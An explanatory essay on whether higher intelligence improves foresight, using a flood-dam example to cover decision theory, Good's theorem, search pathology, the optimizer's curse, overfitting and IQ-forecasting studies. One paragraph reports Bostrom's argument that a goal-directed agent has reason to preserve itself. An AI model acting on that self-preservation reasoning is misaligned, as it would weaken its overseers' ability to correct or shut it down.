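# Does higher intelligence reliably improve the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions?

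## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

Many arguments about people, organisations, species and machines depend on the assumption that a more intelligent agent foresees more of what its actions will cause, and therefore chooses better and lasts longer. Employers assume a version of this when they hire by test score, as do biologists when they ask why large brains evolved, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) when they describe what a machine far more capable than any person would do. For people, intelligence means the general cognitive ability that batteries of tests measure, and for other agents it means the ability to model the world and reach goals across many tasks. The assumption combines at least four claims, and even in an ordinary case, such as a town's decision about a dam, some of them can be true while others are false.

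Suppose a river floods a town every few years, and the council must decide whether to dam it upstream. One councillor is much more intelligent than her colleagues. She may be better at forecasting events, such as how much rain will fall in the next decade. She may also be better at predicting the effects of an intervention, an action that changes the system she is making predictions about. In this case, she would have to predict what the dam will do to the river and to the people who live beside it. Foresight is this narrower skill of predicting what will follow from each action open to her. It may help her choose better between the dam, higher banks and moving the lowest streets, and the town may survive better as a result.

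Someone can forecast events well without being able to predict the consequences of their own actions. Records from many valleys might show that towns with dams flood more often than towns without them, because people build dams on rivers that flood. A forecaster who treats a dam as a sign of flood risk will predict floods well, but a councillor who votes against a dam because of the same pattern is wrongly assuming that dams cause the flooding. Families may also build on the old flood plain once a dam makes it look safe, and rainfall records don't include that change.

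Foresight also doesn't guarantee a good choice. The councillor may foresee exactly what each option would lead to and still vote for the one that wins her the next election, or be outvoted by colleagues who foresaw less. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence and finds the one based on predictive ability strong in most respects but unable to explain how predictions turn into benefits. Chen therefore adds a separate ability to benefit from predictions.

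Finally, a good decision can end badly, because its quality depends on what anyone could have known when making it, while survival depends on what happens afterward. The council may build a dam to withstand anything less than a thousand-year flood, and a thousand-year flood may arrive in the third spring. A village on a hill may stay dry even though its founders never thought about floods.

### Intelligence as prediction and steering

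The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". On his account, a more intelligent agent is, other things being equal, more likely to recognise which steps would serve its goals, and so more likely to reach them. He also argues that an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence. Having that reason doesn't mean the agent will manage to survive.

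Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday, even if he foresees the agony perfectly. Parfit thought him irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man need not be unintelligent, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense concerns means, not ends. So the claim about choice has to be that more intelligent agents choose better by their own aims, even if other people find those aims dreadful.

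Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means acting to bring about one state of the world rather than another. There is only one reality to check predictions against, so two minds with the same starting information should come to agree as they get better at predicting. Minds that are equally good at steering can still aim for different outcomes. For example, two equally skilled engineers, one working for the farmers below a dam and the other for the power company, should agree about how fast the reservoir will fill but disagree about how full to keep it.

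They support the division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, an agent that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities, which can be more or less accurate, and a utility function, which can rank outcomes in any order. They add that real minds do not separate cleanly into these two parts, because good prediction requires experiments, and experiments have to be planned. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether the valley floor will hold a dam has to decide where to drill. Foresight involves both prediction and steering, since steering requires a prediction for each action the agent might take.

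### How far could prediction go?

Sceptics question how much extra intelligence improves foresight. In the blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that there is a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Uncertainty accumulates as a predictor looks further ahead, and past some point "[f]urther computational power doesn't help you" (quoted in an early draft of *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, 2016). *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, argues that exponential growth in knowledge may bring only linear growth in the ability to predict and plan. Its main example is chaos, the tendency of tiny measurement errors to grow until they swamp a forecast.

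The paper also reports an experiment on chess, where chaos plays no part. The chess program Stockfish chose the next move in 100 half-played games, with the number of positions it could search doubling from one test to the next. Its choices were compared with the three best moves found in each game by a search of 2³⁴ positions, which took about four hours. At first, Stockfish's choices rapidly got closer to this standard as it searched more positions. The improvement then levelled off, and a search of 2³⁰ positions (about a billion) was no more likely to find the best move than one of 2²³ (about eight million).

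That is a real case of more thinking helping very little, but it concerns one program. Stockfish chose the moves and its own evaluations were the standard for judging them, so the experiment could not detect strong moves that Stockfish undervalues at every depth. Such moves must exist, because AlphaZero, a program built on neural networks, beat Stockfish heavily in a thousand-game match reported in the same paper. Extra search was therefore helping Stockfish very little even though better moves were available.

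In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, written partly in answer to Lawrence, Kaj Sotala treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best further one's goals. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people may be nowhere near them. Sotala cites the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest on world events associated with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its most accurate participants, the superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. At least some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on it, so they probably did not weigh vastly more factors than everyone else. Sotala infers that modest improvements to a model can let it predict much further ahead. People also seem to hold only about three causal factors and six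 steps in mind when they imagine how a situation will unfold, while computer simulations already handle thousands of variables.

The superforecasters' results show that it is possible to predict better than the ordinary contestant on questions that resolve within a year or so. They cannot show how much improvement is possible beyond the best people, and Sotala concedes that the size of a machine's edge is unclear. The results are also hard to apply to the four claims, because the project selected superforecasters for their accuracy, not their intelligence. Intelligence might explain most of the difference in accuracy between people, or little of it.

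Following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, Sotala argues that skilled judgement develops only where stable cues precede outcomes and feedback is quick and clear. This condition matters as much as the review's argument about limits. Weather forecasters and chess masters work under such conditions and perform well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers mostly do not, and perform badly. A town council may build one dam in a generation, so its members get almost no practice at predicting a dam's effects, however clever they are.

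The dispute also looks less stark if we separate skill relative to rivals from skill relative to the problem. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess champion Magnus Carlsen as an example. His being better than you at chess mainly means that he will beat you, probably even after giving away a rook, not that he plays perfectly. They call one predictor "efficient" relative to another when the weaker one cannot tell in which direction the stronger one errs. For example, aliens with millennia of extra science would still misjudge the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but nobody on Earth could tell whether their figure was too high or too low.

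Some problems leave no room for improvement. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a player can search the whole game, so more computing power adds nothing. In a contest between rivals, though, a small advantage can decide the outcome. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* accepts this. A machine that sees stock prices five seconds further ahead than other traders can dominate the market, and by the paper's estimate a player who finds the better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. The sceptics could therefore be right that more intelligence adds little foresight, while the people they criticise are right that it can decide who wins. Which of these matters depends on the threat. A small edge in foresight is worth money when haggling with a contractor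 over the price of the dam, but the river is not a rival, and foreseeing its floods slightly better than the next town does will not keep the water out.

### Measuring the links

If intelligence means skill at prediction, more intelligent agents predict better by definition and the claim needs no test. Both sides come close to defining it this way. The sceptical paper equates greater intelligence with a better ability to predict and to select actions, and Yudkowsky and Soares remark that better predictors concentrate their expectations on the truth "almost by definition". Testing the claim requires measuring intelligence separately from the predictions it is supposed to explain.

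For people, that measure is usually IQ, a score on a set of tests of abilities such as reasoning, vocabulary, memory and speed. Test makers scale it so that the average in a reference population is 100 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is 15. A score of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2%. IQ gives a person's rank among people, not an amount of intelligence, so a score of 130 does not mean 30% more intelligence than average. It does not carry over to machines or animals, and Chen complains that journalists who give AI systems IQ tests mislead the public.

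The predictions need a scoring method that doesn't reward exaggeration. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why the obvious method, rewarding a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened, does reward it. If she thinks an event is 80% likely and says so, her average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (they print 0.64, which leaves out the second term). If she claims to be certain that it will happen, her average reward is 0.8.

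The Brier score squares the error, which removes the temptation to claim false certainty. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% can therefore expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 by saying 80%, and 0.20 by claiming certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a logarithmic score, which gives the same total whether one treats sky and pavement as one question or two.

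Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and confusing them doubles or halves every result. The version above runs from 0 to 1. The other runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for both outcomes, "happens" and "does not happen", so the same successful 80% forecast scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.5 on the 0-to-2 scale. Sotala reports on the 0-to-2 scale that superforecasters averaged 0.25 at the end of the contest's first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. On the 0-to-1 scale, those figures would be 0.125 and 0.185.

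Forecasters are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is desirable, but it doesn't require any ability to tell one case from another. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21, and a forecaster who could tell wet days from dry ones would have a much lower (better) score.

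These tools suit forecasts of events. Foresight is harder to score because we see the result of only the chosen option. If the town builds the dam, nobody will see whether it would have flooded without one. Researchers therefore need experiments, many similar decisions, or artificial settings that they can run twice. To judge choices, they must also determine what the chooser wanted and could have known. To study survival, they must follow people or species for a long time.

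The claim also has versions of different strength. It could mean that more intelligent agents predict consequences better on average, across many agents and decisions. It could mean that they do so in nearly every kind of setting, so that one can count on it in the next case. Or it could mean that each further gain in intelligence improves foresight, without limit. Studies of people mostly report correlations, which are direct evidence only about the first version.

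Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is 1 when the data lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 when they show no straight-line trend. Suppose IQ and forecasting accuracy correlate at r = 0.2. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so the best straight-line prediction puts her accuracy 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above average. Across people, the standard deviation of these predictions is 0.2 times that of actual accuracy. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so IQ accounts for 0.2² = 0.04, or 4%, of the variance in accuracy. The other 96% comes from everything else, including measurement error.

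If both quantities follow bell curves, an r of 0.2 also means that the more intelligent of two people picked at random is the better forecaster about 56% of the time. At r = 0.5, it would be two-thirds of the time. The 56% would be useful to an agency hiring hundreds of forecasters, but it would be little help to a council deciding which of two members to believe about the dam. A correlation among people, whatever its size, also covers only the range of human intelligence, so it doesn't test the claim that the gains continue without limit.

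## In theory, when does more thinking or information improve a choice?

Decision theorists have proved that an idealised agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing between several acts. In the best-known proof, from 1967, the statistician I. J. Good showed that her expected utility is at least as high if she looks first as if she chooses straight away. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each result is. Good's idealised agent has a definite probability for everything that matters to the decision, revises those probabilities exactly as probability theory requires, and always picks the act with the highest expected utility.

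Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell (2024) retells in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. He has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything you know about the race. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, why use the second to decide your bet? Good answered that you should expect to do better with it. Torsell points out that others had reached much the same answer earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

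### The proof

The flood-prone town illustrates the proof. Suppose it owns temporary barriers that always work and cost 10 (in thousands of pounds, say) to put up each spring. A flood without them costs 100, and the chance of a flood in any year is 0.2. If the council knows nothing else, it should put the barriers up, because that costs 10 a year, while leaving them in store costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 a year on average.

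Now suppose a gauge upstream gives a free forecast that is right 90% of the time, whether or not a flood is coming. It will correctly forecast a flood in 18% of years (0.2 × 0.9) and give a false alarm in 8% (0.8 × 0.1). It will forecast no flood in the other 74%, which includes the 2% of all years in which it misses a flood. The table splits each act's average yearly result between the two forecasts.

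| | Gauge forecasts a flood | Gauge forecasts no flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put up the barriers | −2.6 | −7.4 | −10 |
| Leave them in store | −18 | −2 | −20 |
| Better act for each forecast | −2.6 | −2 | −4.6 |

Without the gauge, the council has to choose a whole row, and the better row gives −10. With the gauge, it can choose the better entry in each column, which gives −4.6. Choosing column by column can't do worse than choosing one row, because the entries in that row are still available. That is the whole proof. In symbols, where P(e) is the probability of seeing evidence e and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen it,

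Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e).

The left side is the average of the maxima, and the right side is the maximum of the averages. Ahmed and Salow compare this to tax policy in *Don't Look Now*. If every American state adopts the tax rates that give its residents the highest income, total income across the country will be at least as high as under any single set of rates applied nationwide.

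Evidence does not improve a choice when the same act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. If the gauge were right only 60% of the time, the council should put up the barriers even after a forecast of no flood, so the gauge would save nothing. It lowers the average cost only if it is right more than about 69% of the time. A perfect gauge would cut the average cost to 2, because the council would put up the barriers only one year in five.

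The result is only about averages. Ahmed and Salow note that a tip can still mislead. In 2% of years, the 90% gauge will miss a flood, and the town will be flooded with its barriers still in storage.

### What the proof takes for granted

"Free" here means taking no time as well as no money. Thinking takes time, so this condition excludes much of it. A council that debates its response to a flood until the water arrives has lost the time it needed to prepare.

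The guarantee also requires that gathering information leave the world unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it early to check that it's dry. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader can find out for free who the villain is in a crime novel, but she would then no longer enjoy it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee breaks down in games between several players, when actions alter the probabilities of the states that the agent is uncertain about. This is a problem for foresight because the people affected by a council's decisions also watch what the council does. For example, families who see surveyors measuring the valley may start building on the flood plain before anyone has voted for a dam.

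The agent must also be sure that she will use the evidence well. Skyrms describes a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly from an experiment and then picks the worst act available. An agent who knew she would do this would be right to avoid evidence.

Ahmed and Salow think that the theorem can fail even for an agent who reasons well, if her eyesight is poor. They imagine an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows this to three neighbouring directions, with the true one in the middle. If the hand is at an odd position, two of the three are even, so "even" looks twice as likely as "odd", and vice versa. Suppose bets on odd and on even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar. She should refuse both before looking, but after looking she will always buy the losing one. She can't correct for this by betting on the middle direction, because she can't tell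 which three directions her glance has left open. Ahmed and Salow admit that it isn't obvious how to describe such evidence, and an agent with sharper eyes would not have the problem.

Good's agent has a single probability for each event. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can leave an agent worse off if she has only a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 40%, and judges each option by its worst case. If she can adopt a policy of ignoring the information, it never leaves her worse off.

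Skyrms extends the theorem to thinking, which can change an agent's mind without any new observation, and to cases where she can't say in advance what kind of thing she might learn. She must trust the coming change of mind. If she supposes that an hour's thought will lead her to put the chance of a flood at 60%, then on that supposition she should put it at 60% now. A councillor who expects to talk herself into whatever is cheapest does not meet this condition. For an agent who does, when thinking is free, it is worth doing for the same reason that free evidence is worth having.

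### Trusting a broken gauge

Suppose the gauge is broken and its forecasts are no better than coin tosses, but the council still believes they are right 90% of the time. The council will put up the barriers in half of all years, which costs an average of 5 a year over the long run. In the other half it will leave them in store, and floods will come in a fifth of those years, which adds an average of 10. The total is 15 a year, compared with 10 if the council had ignored the gauge.

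The council meets the theorem's conditions. It expects −4.6 by its own probabilities, and Good proved only that looking is better by the agent's own probabilities. According to Torsell, Hosiasson assumed in one argument that a bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies, and concluded that more evidence brings actual gains at least as large as less evidence would. In her other argument she dropped that assumption, and her conclusion was only about the gains the bettor expects. Only this second argument applies to a very intelligent agent with bad probabilities, and better arithmetic will not make those probabilities match the real frequencies.

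Whether she can recover depends on which possibilities she considered at the start. Say she starts 99% sure that the gauge is right 90% of the time and allows a 1% chance that it is worthless. After ten years in which it has been right five times and wrong five times, she should be about 63% sure that it is worthless. But if she gave that possibility no chance at the start, its probability stays at zero however many times the gauge is wrong. Her model of the world is then misspecified, meaning that it leaves out the truth. More data make her more certain of whichever of her false hypotheses fits best, and more computing power lets her work out its implications more precisely.

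A more intelligent agent is more likely to consider that the gauge might be broken, and to notice that her errors are too frequent for a gauge that is right 90% of the time. But she needs years of records to do this, and she also becomes somewhat hesitant to trust gauges that work. For a decision as rare as building a dam, those records may not exist.

### Looking further ahead

Few planners can follow every chain of consequences to its end. In a procedure called minimax, a chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is, and works backwards, assuming each side will pick its best move. Starting in 1980, computer scientists including Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found games in which looking further ahead with minimax leads to worse moves, an effect called lookahead pathology.

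For example, suppose a program classifies positions as won or lost and is wrong about one in ten of them. A player has two moves, and both lead to positions that are lost for her. The program will wrongly find a winning move if it misclassifies either position. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, almost double the program's error rate without looking a move ahead.

Errors can also cancel out. If both moves actually win, the program has to misjudge both resulting positions to rate hers as lost, and the chance of that is only 1%. Whether looking ahead helps therefore depends on the game. One example is a game in which every position offers two moves and a player who can win always has exactly one winning move. If the errors are independent, a search two moves deep misjudges about 17% of positions. At four moves it misjudges 26% of lost positions and 27% of won ones, and at six moves 35% and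 38%. The program would be more accurate if it judged each position without looking ahead. In some infinite games, the chance of picking a correct move falls towards that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, partly because more and more of the available moves get the same score.

Real chess programs, by contrast, play better the deeper they search, according to *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008). In the previous section's Stockfish experiment, the extra search stopped helping but did no evident harm. In *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007) examined three features of a game together: the number of moves available at each turn, the number of different scores the program can give a position, and the similarity between neighbouring positions. The last two help in chess. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, since a player who has lost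 her queen will usually still be in trouble a move later, and this makes errors less likely to mislead. Fine-grained scores also produce fewer ties than a plain "won" or "lost". *Pathology in Heuristic Search* modelled positions with real-number values and found that a suitable model of the errors was enough to make the pathology disappear.

Don Beal and Martin Smith (1994) found that deeper search improves a chess program's play even if the program scores the final positions at random, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. This is probably because the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the search tends to select positions that leave the player more moves to choose from. Having more moves is usually an advantage in chess.

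An agent that suspects the problem can allow for it. The same wiki mentions a version of minimax, proposed by Nau and co-workers, that accounts for how likely each evaluation is to be wrong. In their tests it outperformed ordinary minimax and never showed the pathology. The method requires a good estimate of the agent's own error rate, which a chess program can get from millions of finished games. A council tracing the effects of a dam through ten stages of local politics has no comparable data, and doesn't know whether its problem resembles chess or the games in which a shallower search does better.

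### Choosing the best of many estimates

The 19% error came from picking the better of two uncertain scores, and the same kind of error occurs whenever people choose the option with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who chooses this way should expect the option to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

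Suppose that engineers propose three flood schemes whose benefits only just cover their costs. Each estimate of a scheme's net benefit is the true value, zero, plus an error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average. With four schemes it will be 1.03, with ten it will be 1.54, and with 100 it will be about 2.5. So the more of these schemes a council compares, the more it will tend to overestimate the benefit of the one that looks best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution behind these figures. The highest of n independent estimates is below x only if all n of them are, so if each has probability Φ(x) of being below x, the highest has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Its average is n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, where φ is the bell curve itself. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022)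 gives a general version of this formula.

The general proof compares the option the council picks with the truly best option. The council picks the option with the highest estimate, so its pick has an estimate at least as high as the best option's. Its pick also has a true value no higher than the best option's. The pick's estimate must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own. Since the estimates are unbiased, the best option's estimate equals its true value on average, so the council's average disappointment can't be less than zero.

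Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good. If the three schemes are actually worth −1, 0 and 1, the council picks the best one 73% of the time and its average disappointment falls to 0.54. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, it picks the best one 92% of the time and its average disappointment is 0.21. The original paper gave these disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Errors that all the estimates share do less harm, since they don't favour one scheme over another.

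Smith and Winkler correct the estimates by treating each one as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior belief about how much such schemes are usually worth. If true values average zero with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the council should multiply each estimate by τ² / (τ² + σ²). If τ and σ are equal, this halves every estimate. If all such schemes are worth almost nothing, τ is close to zero, and so is the corrected value of even the proposal with the highest estimate.

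Halving every estimate gives the council a more accurate forecast and may lead it to build nothing, but it doesn't change the order of the schemes. The order can change when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose τ is 1 again, and a new kind of floodgate has an estimated benefit of 3 with an error of 2, while higher banks have an estimated benefit of 2 with an error of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 for the floodgate and 1.6 for the banks, so the council should raise the banks. A long list of proposals is more likely to contain one like the floodgate, which ranks first mainly because its estimate is so rough.

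Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior, but part of it can come from the estimates themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published a similar paper in 2007, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much the options differ while correcting each estimate. If 100 estimates have a variance of 1.1, and their errors alone would produce a variance of 1, the true values have a variance of only about 0.1, so the council should multiply each estimate by about 0.09. With three estimates, this calculation would be little better than a guess.

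Ben-Haim also offers a method that needs no prior. The council sets a minimum acceptable benefit and calculates how far each estimate could be too high before the benefit fell below that minimum. It divides that amount by the estimate's likely error and picks the scheme with the largest result. If the minimum is 1, the floodgate scores (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and the banks score (2 − 1) / 0.5 = 2, so the council again picks the banks. It still has to know how rough each estimate is. A more intelligent agent can therefore protect itself against the optimizer's curse fairly easily when it has plenty of comparable cases, but less well when its options are few or new.

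### Learning the noise

An agent that has to learn its estimates from experience, rather than being given them as in the cases so far, can go wrong by fitting a small sample too closely. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton took London's daily temperatures for the year 2000 and fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 readings. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more often, so it fitted the 30 readings more closely. But when they tested the curves on other readings, the error fell as the degree rose to 4 and then increased at higher degrees.

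They explain this with a standard formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we fit the same kind of curve to many samples, bias is the gap between the average fitted curve and the true one. Variance is how much the fitted curves differ between samples, and noise is the scatter in the data that no curve could predict. A flexible curve has little bias but a lot of variance, because it fits the chance features of each sample. In an artificial example where the true curve had degree 3, polynomials of degree 2 predicted better than those of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 polynomials could have matched the true curve.

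The degree-2 curve is also a simple example of a misspecified model. Variance shrinks as readings accumulate, so with enough readings the degree-10 curve would predict more accurately. The degree-2 curve would approach its best possible approximation, and further readings would not improve it. A simple model can therefore be a good choice for an agent with little data, but keeping it after much more data has arrived limits the agent's accuracy.

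Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that people's rules of thumb exploit this effect. A person who uses the rule they call take-the-best to guess which of two cities is larger starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, she picks that city and ignores the other clues. Across 20 data sets on subjects from psychology to economics, the rule used an average of 2.4 clues and predicted better than multiple regression, a standard statistical method that used all the available clues, an average of 7.7. Asked to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists expected the rule to be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression.

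In a test by Nick Chater and colleagues, take-the-best matched or beat a neural network and other complex methods when it had 40% of the cities or fewer to learn from, but lost to them when it had more. Brighton later argued that this test favoured the complex methods because it included cities they had already seen, and in his reanalysis take-the-best won at every sample size. But Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best did worse than a version of it that did more calculation. They conclude that the accuracy of any such rule depends on how well it fits its environment.

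Gigerenzer and Brighton name Good among those who believe that more information is always better, and report that it can reduce accuracy even when it is free. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which describes an agent who gives some prior probability to every pattern she thinks possible and wouldn't be persuaded of an implausible one by 30 cases. An analyst who fits a regression to 30 cases and trusts the resulting weights completely is, like the council with the broken gauge, trusting her evidence more than it deserves. Good's agent still needs sensible priors, however, so Gigerenzer and Brighton's point that every method of learning depends on assumptions about which patterns will occur applies to her too.

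Statisticians call this fault overfitting, and it is easy to detect. An analyst can fit her model to part of her data and check its predictions against the rest. An intelligent agent can also use take-the-best where it does better on such checks, so these results are evidence against complicated models, not against intelligence. But the check leaves less data for fitting the model, and it works only if the future resembles the past, which may not be true once the town has a dam.

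### Information that breaks an agreement

In all these cases, the problem comes from the agent's own estimates, but perfectly accurate information can also do harm when several people learn it at once. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined what information is worth to society, assuming perfect, costless markets. In a passage quoted in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), he considers a community of similar people who could all learn the future with certainty, and concludes that they should pay nothing for that knowledge. The blogger objects that this contradicts common sense.

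In a stronger effect, now named after Hirshleifer, public information leaves everyone worse off because it makes insurance impossible. Suppose two farmers work opposite banks of a river that floods exactly one of their farms each year, with both equally likely to be hit. The dry farm produces 100 sacks of grain and the flooded one produces none. Each farmer values grain by the square root of the number of sacks, since the first few keep her family alive and the last few make little difference. If they agree to share the harvest, each gets 50 sacks for certain, worth √50 ≈ 7.1. Without an agreement, each has an even chance of 100 sacks or none, worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 on average.

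Now suppose a forecaster announces which farm will flood before the farmers have agreed to share. The farmer who will stay dry has no reason to share, so the value of each farmer's prospects, judged before the announcement, falls from 7.1 to 5. A guaranteed 25 sacks is also worth 5, so each farmer would have given up as many as half of the 50 sacks she would get by sharing to prevent the announcement. Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because the information changes what the other farmer will agree to.

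A farmer who learned the forecast in secret would gain from it. She would share when her own farm was going to flood and refuse when it wasn't. This would be worth about 8.5 to her and would lower her neighbour's prospects to about 3.5. But if the neighbour knows that she can foresee floods, he will realise that she offers to share only when her own farm is about to flood, and he will refuse. Without sharing, both are back at 5. She would therefore have been better off without her foresight, or at least without her neighbour knowing about it, even though it is perfect and free.

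The blogger's common sense is right about most forecasts, because people can usually use them for more than renegotiating. If a warning let the threatened farmer carry more than about 17 sacks to safety, both farmers would be better off with the forecast, even without insurance. They would do better still by agreeing to share before anyone looks at the forecast, then using the warning to save what they can. An intelligent farmer could work this out, but she can't arrange it alone. Her neighbour must believe that she hasn't looked yet, and they need some way to make whoever turns out to be lucky keep the agreement.

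## Do more intelligent people forecast more accurately?

More intelligent people do forecast more accurately on average. Studies have found this among English people over 50 judging how long they will live, Finnish men predicting inflation, and volunteers forecasting world events for an American government agency. But the link is fairly weak. In the agency's tournaments, the correlation was a little over 0.2, which means that picking the more intelligent of two forecasters would identify the more accurate one only slightly more often than a coin toss.

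### Forecasts about life and money

In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), the economist Chris Dawson studied 3,946 English people over 50 who had been asked in a survey how likely they were to live to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. He compared their answers with official life tables, which show what proportion of people of a given age and sex survive to each later age. After he allowed for smoking, drinking, illness and how long people's parents had lived, the answers still differed from the tables by about 18 percentage points on average, but more intelligent people's answers were closer.

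The University of Bath's press release *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025) reports that people in the bottom 2.5% by IQ make errors more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5%. People's test scores suggest a smaller gap. Errors were roughly 10% smaller for each additional standard deviation of measured IQ, so someone two standard deviations below average would make errors about one and a half times as large as someone two above. The press release's figure fits a second estimate, based on people's genes, in which errors shrank by about 18% per standard deviation.

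Dawson used genes because intelligent people also tend to have more money and schooling, either of which might improve their forecasts. Parents pass on a random half of their genetic variants to each child, so a child's variants are partly a matter of chance. Many variants have a tiny association with IQ, and adding these up gives each person a polygenic score. Suppose that people whose score is one point higher have IQs 0.1 standard deviations higher on average, and make errors 2% smaller. Mendelian randomization divides 2% by 0.1 to estimate that raising IQ by one standard deviation would make errors about 20% smaller.

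That conclusion depends on three assumptions. First, the polygenic score must predict IQ, which is easy to check. Second, people with high and low scores must be alike in everything else that affects forecasting. Genetic variants are inherited at random only within families, and Dawson compared people from different families, so he adjusted for ancestry and for parents' schooling and occupations. Third, the variants must affect forecasts only through IQ, which nobody can check directly. For example, variants that raise IQ might also make people more patient with survey questions. Dawson got similar results when he added a second polygenic score, for general cognition, but the two scores track nearly the same trait and probably share the same faults.

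A bigger problem is that Dawson compared each forecast with the life table rather than with how long the person lived. A woman of 60 who has noticed a worrying symptom might give herself a 40% chance of reaching 75, when the table puts it at 85%. Her answer would count as an error of 45 points even if she died at 66. So the study shows that more intelligent people give answers closer to the average survival odds for people like them. They may understand their own prospects better, or they may just know the averages and answer more carefully. The link with intelligence also weakened, though it didn't disappear, when Dawson allowed for people who answered exactly 0, 50 or 100%.

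*Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (Dawson, 2023) compared 36,312 people's forecasts of their finances with the later change in their household income. Each year, a British survey had asked them whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same a year later. Dawson counted any income change within 5% either way as no change. The survey had also tested their memory, verbal fluency, reasoning and arithmetic. With income, education and other circumstances held equal, people two standard deviations above average on these tests were 22% more likely to be right than people two below. They were also 35% less likely to be extremely optimistic, which meant expecting to be better off and ending up worse off.

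But they were 53% more likely to be extremely pessimistic. Better forecasting should reduce both excessive optimism and excessive pessimism, so part of the difference seems to come from a gloomier outlook. Dawson suggests that intelligence helps people override an automatic tendency towards optimism.

The percentages also make the effect sound larger than it is. Only 31% of the forecasts were right, and about 29% would have been right if expectations and outcomes were unrelated. Before any adjustments, the correlation between test scores and being right was just 0.03. Both the accuracy and the correlation are probably low largely because of how accuracy was measured. People had only three answers to choose from, and few were probably thinking of household income adjusted for inflation and family size. A year's income also depends on unexpected redundancies and promotions. The link between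 intelligence and forecasting skill could therefore be stronger than the one measured here.

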